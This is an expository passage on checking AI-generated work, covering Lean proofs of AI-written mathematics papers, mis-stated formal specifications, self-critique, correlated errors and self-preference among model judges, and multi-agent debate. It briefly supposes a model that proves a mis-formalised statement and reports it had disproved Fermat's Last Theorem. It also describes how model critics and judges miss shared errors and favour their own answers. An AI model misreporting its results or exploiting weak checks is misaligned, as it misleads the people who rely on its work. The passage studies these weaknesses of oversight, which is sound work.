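But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with code are safer. They involved only one error, and since about 55% of the papers had no code, it would probably have turned up in one of those even if Lean made no difference. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the code.

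OpenAI warned in its notes on the release that some results without formal proofs might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. Within days, 14 other manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call normal for mathematics at this level. OpenAI promises in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean proofs as it obtains them. Until then, people have to check roughly 400 of the papers by reading the arguments.

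Even when a paper has Lean code, the code may prove less than the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Its code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in every case, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with a Lean proof could easily assume it does.

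For the other 250 or so, somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. In mid-November, Xena reported that nobody had yet done this check and the other necessary tests systematically, but that there was no reason to expect failures.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

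Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a plausible Lean version that uses "natural numbers" in place of positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

Someone would probably notice this mistake, because no proof of the statement would compile. But a model asked to prove or disprove the statement could prove its negation, and then report that it had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the formal statement is false.

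Other mistakes make a hard theorem easy. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Here are a correct version and a faulty one, where N and p are natural numbers:

- For every N, there is a p such that p > N and both p and p + 2 are prime.
- For every N, there is a p such that, if p > N, then both p and p + 2 are prime.

In Lean, the two versions differ by one symbol. The faulty version can be proved in one line by choosing p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than N, the condition after "if" is false, and logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. Lean would accept this proof, although it establishes nothing about primes.

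One way to catch the mistake is to change the statement into something known to be false and see whether it is still provable. If p + 2 is changed to p + 1, the correct version becomes the false claim that infinitely many primes come right after another prime, when 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The faulty version is still provable by choosing p = 0, so something is wrong with it. Lean can check both proofs, but a person or a model has to think of the test.

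If a trusted version of a theorem's statement already exists, a program can compare the new version with it. Anthropic used such a program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, whose contents human experts check carefully. A new theorem usually has no trusted version to compare with.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The Xena blog describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed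 to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list.

He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable up to a point. If one definition described the wrong group, the list would be missing the real one, so the theorem would be false and a proof of it shouldn't compile. But a definition loose enough to cover groups it shouldn't would make the theorem easier to prove, as with the twin primes.

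Mistakes in definitions can also spread, because later theorems reuse those definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into formal language, but warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

### How often the formal statement is wrong

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined the reference specifications in CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether models can write programs and prove them correct in Lean. Each specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. The researchers found specifications that were arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 entries, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted.

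Some of these specifications may be defensible, because an English description can have more than one sensible reading. But even if half of them are, a quarter of the benchmark is still wrong. The error rate could be quite different for research mathematics, where the informal statements are usually more precise but the definitions are much longer.

The audit used three systems of AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Models can therefore help find faults that people have let through, but the count of 80 gives neither their catch rate nor their false-alarm rate.

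One way to score a model's specification is to have the kernel check a proof that it is equivalent to a reference specification. Sosso and colleagues found that this method fails when the two specifications express different but defensible readings of the same description. If the reference is wrong, a model has to repeat the mistake to be marked correct.

Deciding whether a formal statement matches an informal one is much like a support check, and a model can get it wrong in the same ways. The kernel checks the proof, so nobody needs to read it, but a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean should still read the statement and its definitions. The kernel's check also doesn't show whether somebody had already proved the theorem.

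### Tests, proofs and what the user wanted

Software tests can have the same problem. Suppose an editor asks a model for a program that removes duplicates from a list of references, and the tests run the program on ten lists and check the output for duplicates. A program that deletes every reference would pass all ten tests because its output contains no duplicates.

A proof that a program's output never contains duplicates covers every possible list instead of the ten in a test, but a program that always returns an empty list would still satisfy the specification. The specification also has to require that every work in the original list appears in the output. Even then, no test or proof can determine whether a preprint and its published version should count as the same work. Somebody has to decide that based on what the editor wants the list for.

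The largest recent set of software proofs uses a deliberately narrow specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. A fuzz test that finds nothing shows only that the inputs it tried were safe, whereas a proof can cover all inputs up to a given size.

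EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 fuzz-test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs are limited to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

This rules out many security holes, and Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. But a library for reading images could satisfy the specification and still show every picture upside down. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach. And because they are about compiled code, they don't automatically carry over to versions compiled for other kinds of processor, including those in most laptops and phones. A person therefore has to judge whether the proof covers how they plan to use the library.

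A proof may also be about a simplified model of a program instead of the program itself. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, first proved that a model of its balance checks was correct, and later proved that the code was equivalent to the model. Anyone relying only on the first proof would have had to trust that the code matched the model.

Even so, that first proof was useful, because the company found a bug in the design while working on it, before anybody had written the code. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) also reports that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to construct proofs. This is one company's experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it makes sense, because a proof with a missing step won't compile, so a model can't pass over a doubtful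 step as a reviewer can.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, similarly distinguish finding bugs from showing that code is correct. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software package into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that a run in which the model does everything can't yet establish that the code is correct, because nobody has confirmed that the model chose the right specification and assumptions. Their employer has an interest in this conclusion because it sells verification services, but the CLEVER audit supports the conclusion.

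In Google DeepMind's system for verifying software, an agent writes the specifications under human guidance. Other agents then look for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes using the system to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, a private messaging service.

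The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. A person who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs and read only the 26,000 lines. At 50 lines to a page, that is still about 520 pages.

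## Why a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

A critic model works in much the same way as the model whose work it checks, and has probably learned from much of the same text, so it may make the same mistakes. In self-critique, the two are the same model. Lean's kernel, which checks formal proofs, works nothing like the model that wrote the proof, so a mistake by the model is no reason to expect the same mistake from the kernel.

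### Asking a model to check itself

Early studies of self-critique reported large improvements. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that much of the improvement came from outside help. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the models relied only on their own reviews. In the other, which copied the earlier studies, the process stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct one.

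| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of self-critique | Stopping at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When self-critique stops at the correct answer, it can fix wrong answers but never spoil right ones. Being asked to review an answer also reveals that the answer is wrong. The common-sense questions have five options, so after a wrong first answer, guessing at random among the other four would find the right one within two tries half the time. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, so its actual score of 89.7% is very weak evidence that it could find its own mistakes.

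Without the correct answers, the models were bad at judging whether to change their own. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

Some of the earlier success of self-critique came from better instructions. On one writing task, self-critique had raised a model's score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the request for a review explained the task more fully than the original request. When Huang and colleagues put the full explanation in the original request, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-critique lowered the score to 75.1.

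Those models are now old, but *MatSciBench* (2025) found much the same thing with five newer ones, none of them using extended reasoning. On materials science questions, self-critique worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the review had reported a problem that didn't exist.

False alarms do the most damage when most first answers are right. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and its review flags half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. Even if it corrects all 5 wrong answers it flags, it puts 9 right ones at risk. This fits the materials science test, where accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones.

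### Models that reason before answering

Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they correct mistakes along the way. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19.1 checks of recent steps in each stretch of reasoning, compared with 6.1 checks of a finished answer. When a model corrected a recent step, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one. Checks of finished answers were less useful, since earlier studies had found that most of them repeat the answer whether or not it is right.

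This may be why a separate round of self-critique adds so little. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as authors and critics on nine sets of problems. They measured a critic's value as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If an author model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that pass the critic are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the critic came from another model family. The strongest reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Phrases such as "let me check" already appeared in 96% of Qwen3's ordinary answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, so there were fewer errors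 left for an extra check to catch.

Reasoning training also made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even though it made them better at critiquing answers from other model families. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports a similar gap for the reasoning model QwQ 32B, which flagged 17% of its own flawed reasoning but 44% of another model's.

The other model's flaws may have been easier to see. *Verification Mirage* (2026) avoids this problem by having each critic judge the same wrong answers, which six models had given to questions about medical images. The critics weren't told which model had written each answer. Models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, even after the analysis allowed for lenient critics and for errors that fool everyone.

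In all of these tests, the models critiqued from memory. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) warns that an improvement made with search results or a program's output doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes. The difference matters a great deal for facts but less in mathematics, where the question usually contains everything needed to answer it and more thought can help. Lu and colleagues found larger gains for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual recall, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it.

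Outside evidence can supply that knowledge, as web search did for the physics references and the link-testing program did for broken links.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Using another company's model as the critic avoids self-critique, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly.

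| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a fairly weak baseline, because people who write multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong options, and even two models with nothing in common would tend to pick them. But tempting options don't explain why, after allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other models did, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm.

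More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. This may be partly because good models get only the hardest questions wrong, and those have the most tempting wrong options. But difficulty is probably not the main cause, because similarity increased only slightly on harder questions.

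The measure of agreement adjusts for accuracy, since two good models will often agree just by being right. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach.

If two models each get 70% of four-option questions right, then by chance both would be right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 9%, or 3% of all questions, so their expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

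Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Models more similar to the judge tended to get higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The higher scores were partly deserved, because the models most similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves. Once they controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

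In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from the larger Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. This inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company.

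### What a second critic is worth

Suppose two critics each miss 20% of the faults in a text. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their mistakes have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is the share that each one misses. This follows from the definition of correlation. The extra overlap beyond chance is the share both miss minus p², and r is that extra overlap divided by p(1 − p), its largest possible value when both critics miss the same share.

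If each critic misses 20% of the faults (p = 0.2), the formula for the share both miss becomes 0.04 + 0.16r. At r = 0.6, that share is 13.6%, so the second critic catches only about a third of the faults the first one missed. It would catch four-fifths if their mistakes were independent.

Larger panels have the same problem. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance, a measure of random error, by n. If each pair of scores has a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The panel is therefore worth

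n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent critics. Five critics with r = 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. However many critics join, the total never exceeds 1/r, which here is about 1.7.

This formula applies to averages. If a person instead reviews everything any critic flags, each extra critic can still raise the catch rate, but it also adds false alarms. Two independent critics that each wrongly flag 10% of sound items will together flag 19% of them.

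In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly mistakes correlate between pairs of models, using nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

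A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Judges with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. With independent errors, the expected rate was about 0.02%.

Some of these errors may be reasonable interpretations, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 2.0.

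Pairing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.39 for those pairs and 0.44 for models from the same company. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed by 0.59 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Microsoft's Researcher also pairs a GPT model, which writes, with Claude, which reviews, but it uses newer models for a different task, so its correlation could be quite different.

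*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, is more encouraging about panels. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still beat each judge alone. The choice of model family also mattered more, with correlations of 0.53 between judges in the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Some of the 21 seem to have been the same model with a different prompt, which would explain the higher figure. Adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

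### What sways a model judge

Two models can also share a taste in writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model. A model can't get a large gap just by writing well, because the other models ranked the same answers.

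Showing the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so the models were not simply favoring answers that carried their own names. A model may instead apply the same standards when it writes and when it judges. Without completed rankings from doctors, it's unclear whether a model's own verdict or those of the other seven were more accurate. Either way, a model that leaves something out because it seems unimportant is unlikely to flag the omission in review.

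Other studies suggest that some apparent self-preference is poor judgement. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes choose its own wrong answer, but it might just as easily choose another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared the two cases using models of similar ability. This removed nearly all of the measured self-preference on a mathematics test, but on a broad test of knowledge, 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found that self-preference disappeared after controls were applied. Before that, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored their own answers higher than others', while Grok 4.3 had scored its own lower.

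The preference can extend to a whole model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older open model families judge pairs of answers. The same answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same family as the model that wrote them than from other judges. Controlling for people's opinions of the answers didn't reduce the effect.

Much of the family effect seems to come from familiarity. A language model can calculate how likely it would have been to write each word fragment of a text. On average, the judge was about twice as likely to write each fragment of text from its own family as of text from other families. When the researchers took this into account, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't treat this as proof of a cause, but familiarity would explain a lot, because the errors a model is most likely to write would also look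 the most natural to a similar critic.

The order of the answers mattered too. In 55% of cases, a judge chose a different winner when the two answers swapped places.

In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for who wrote and judged it. Longer medical answers may well be more complete, so this isn't all bias. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long responses scored highly even when paired with unrelated questions. Confident wording might have a similar effect, though neither experiment varied it separately.

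A fabricated citation can change a model's response to a claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points.

Fabricated citations can make models less willing to accept true claims, whereas simple deference to authority should make them more willing. Real citations also raised errors on true claims for six of the seven models. Some models may reject a claim because its reference looks suspicious. On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors for three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, but increased them for three others. The test measured answers about claims, so the effect on a critic's scores could be different. Still, a reference to Hallworth and Perić might make one critic more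 suspicious of a sentence and another less suspicious.

Labels can also affect a model's verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) marked one response as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. On one set of responses, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards whichever response was labelled new, and a Gemini model's by 4%.

### When a critic does help

Critics can still be useful. The AAAI reviewing system, with its several passes and tools, caught far more planted errors than a single prompt did. Training can also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training made even small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions, and that the skill carried over to other models' solutions.

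A critic from another model family is also worth trying, although Kohli found only a small benefit. Lu and colleagues found that critics accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. Knowing which company made each model gives only a rough idea of that similarity. Comparing the mistakes both models make on the same problems would give a better one.

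*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results for critics. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers differed, a critic saw one solution for each different answer, without knowing how many votes each had, and could choose one or keep the majority answer. The critic was either the same small model or gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 117 billion parameters. Both filled in a checklist about each solution, and gpt-oss-120b was also tested without the checklist.

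| Problems | Majority vote | Small model checks itself | gpt-oss-120b with checklist | gpt-oss-120b without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88.5% | 85.1% | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 56.4% | 54.1% | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| Engineering entrance exam (JEEBench) | 24.0% | 21.8% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

The large critic, working without the checklist, corrected 264 wrong answers across the three tests and changed 6 from right to wrong. When the small models used the checklist to review their own answers, they corrected 79 and changed 157 from right to wrong.

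The problems contained all the necessary information, so these were errors of reasoning. In one problem, for example, a girl earns $4 for each lawn she mows after the first four, but the solution counts $4 for every lawn. A small model checking this solution quoted the condition word for word and still marked the calculation as matching it.

A critic should overrule a majority only if its approval is strong enough evidence to outweigh the votes. In early tests on the school problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and one with a single vote was right 9.7% of the time. These are odds of about 3.5 to 1 and 0.11 to 1, so the majority answer is favored by about 32 to 1. A critic's approval of the minority answer outweighs this only if the critic is at least 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. For gpt-oss-120b on the school problems,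 the ratio was 47.5. For the small models judging themselves, it was 1.6, too low to overturn any majority.

The experiment can't show whether the large critic, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded because it was different from the small models or because it was better at mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues also didn't measure how well it would do if it answered the original problems itself. If it scored higher that way, there would be little reason to have the small models write the answers.

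The system also called the critic only when the four answers differed, so it accepted unanimous answers without a check. On the entrance exam, 46% of those answers were wrong.

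## How errors spread over rounds of debate

In a debate, one model's mistake can spread until all the models share it, whereas a mistake that a critic misses stays in the work under review.

### The standard procedure

Most debate experiments follow a procedure from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes an updated answer. The copies repeat this step for a set number of rounds, and the final answer is usually the one that most copies give.

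In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model correctly finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The other uses trial and error and gets 225. After reading both solutions, the second copy corrects the rubies but gets the emeralds wrong, for a total of 560. After another round, it accepts 595.

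In the original experiments, three copies of the 2023 ChatGPT model reached 82% accuracy on arithmetic after two rounds of debate, compared with 67% for a single copy and 69% for a majority vote without debate. On school mathematics, accuracy was 85% with debate, 77% for a single copy and 81% with a vote, though the gap between debate and voting was within the margin of error. Debate also raised the accuracy of short biographies of computer scientists from 66% to 74%, but Du and colleagues did not report a vote for comparison on the factual tests. Debate also used more computation than voting because each copy answered more than once.

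### Arguing before a judge

In another kind of debate, models argue for competing answers without having to agree, and a separate judge, a person or a model, chooses between them. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, explains that the aim is to help the judge assess answers it couldn't produce or verify alone.

In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, weaker models judged debates between stronger ones. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, the judge answered more accurately after a debate than when asked directly. Results on other tasks were mixed, and extra turns brought no significant benefit. One possible explanation is that debate helps mainly by passing information from the article to the judge.

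A confident style can also mislead a language model acting as judge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one model calmly gave a true answer and another gave a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge often chose the false answer and was highly confident in its choice.

The experiments below have no separate judge, and the models vote or try to agree.

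### A simple model of flips

Here is an illustrative model of what happens to accuracy in a debate. Suppose a share a of the answers is right. In each round, every right answer has a chance p of flipping to wrong, and every wrong answer has a chance q of flipping to right. Then

accuracy next round = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q

Suppose a model starts with accuracy a = 0.70, and each round of debate flips a right answer to wrong with probability p = 0.10 and a wrong answer to right with probability q = 0.15. Out of 100 answers, 70 start out right. In the first round, on average, 7 of those become wrong and 4.5 of the 30 wrong answers become right, so accuracy falls to 67.5%. It falls even though wrong answers are more likely to flip, because there are fewer of them. Accuracy drops to 65.6% after the second round and 64.2% after the third.

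The decline stops when gains and losses cancel, at ap = (1 − a)q. Solving for a gives q / (p + q), or 0.60 in this example. Each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap between a and 0.60, because p + q = 0.25.

If each round of debate flips 10% of right answers to wrong and 15% of wrong answers to right, debate helps a group that starts below 60% accuracy. A group at 50% would rise to 52.5% after one round and 54.4% after two. Debate raises accuracy only if the ratio of the wrong-to-right flip rate to the right-to-wrong flip rate is greater than the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, wrong answers must flip at more than 2.3 times the rate of right ones. If 90% are right, they must flip at more than nine times the rate. Self-critique has the same problem when most first answers are right.

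In practice, a model's flip rate depends on what the other models answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, showed GPT-4o the answers of four peers and controlled how many were right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 6% when no peer was right, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. A majority, right or wrong, will therefore tend to convert the rest of the group.

### Why debate may change nothing on average

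*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a theory of why debate often fails to beat a simple vote. The theory treats a model's belief as something like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The model answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. For each answer it reads from another model, it adds a ball of the matching colour.

Suppose the urn holds 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so the model's belief in the right answer is 0.70. It now reads one answer from a model with the same belief. With probability 0.70 that answer is right, and the belief rises to 8/11. With probability 0.30 it is wrong, and the belief falls to 7/11. The expected belief is

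0.70 × 8/11 + 0.30 × 7/11 = 7.7/11 = 0.70

which is the same as before. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, a martingale. A single debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but over many debates the movements cancel out.

The proof assumes that a model's belief equals the average belief of the models whose answers it reads. This holds, for example, when every participant is a copy of the same model and reads all the others' answers. The urn also gets one ball per answer, right or wrong, so a sound argument is no more persuasive than a bad one. That is a strong assumption, because the case for debate is that better arguments should win.

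A vote can still improve on a single model, because the right answer only has to be the most common one. If five models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Suppose each model starts with an urn of 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, then adds a ball for each of the five answers. The average belief in the right answer is still 0.70, but a second vote would be right only 82.6% of the time, because the models have all read the same answers and are now more likely to be wrong together.

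Choi and colleagues compared debate and voting on seven tests, using five copies of a small model. The table shows average accuracy when each copy could read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

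Qwen scored lower after two rounds of debate than with voting, entirely because of arithmetic. Voting got 99% of the sums right, and debate got 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting was still ahead with arithmetic excluded, by 69.7% to 67.2%.

The theory that debate favours neither side is only approximately right. After three rounds of debate, Qwen's arithmetic score had fallen to 67%, compared with 81% for a single copy. Such a large drop would be unlikely if debate favoured neither side.

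### Ways round the martingale

A debate improves on the first answers only if something favours corrections over new mistakes. Choi and colleagues tested an ideal version in which any copy that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from about 71% to 83%. But this method requires knowing the right answer, as did the early self-critique studies that stopped revising once an answer was correct.

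They also tested two rules that need no such knowledge. One has a copy keep its answer if it matches the previous round's majority, and the other has a copy switch to the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised the average after two rounds from 73% to about 76%, which undoes most of the harm from debating but is still slightly below the 76.9% for a plain vote.

Another proposal is to give confident answers more weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that this makes beliefs drift towards the right answer if more confident answers are more likely to be right. The paper also suggests starting with more varied answers, which leaves the martingale in place but raises the initial chance of success.

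The condition about confidence may be hard to meet. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that small models were extremely overconfident in every setting they tested, and that debate made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

Training is a third possibility. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise the answers they read, so that a right answer gains more support than a wrong one. Its theory predicts improvement over the early rounds, with smaller gains each round.

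### Groups that got worse by talking

Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three models, drawn in different combinations from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group answered questions on common sense, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics, then debated for two rounds. The table compares majority votes before and after debate for some of the groups.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
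|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Across ten groups, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of these drops are small enough to be due to chance, but the larger ones aren't. Debate did best on mathematics, where it helped six groups. Checking from memory also tends to help more with mathematics than with facts.

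Overall, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it. Telling the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer didn't noticeably reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases increased them.

### What a second look does without the debate

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks it to think again. To separate this effect from the influence of other models, Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of ten copies of a model for three rounds under three conditions. Each copy read the other nine copies' reasoning in the debate condition, only its own previous answer in the self-correction condition, and reasoning about unrelated problems in the noise condition. Every team then voted.

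| Model and test | One copy, one answer | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
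| Llama 3.1-8B, exam questions | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

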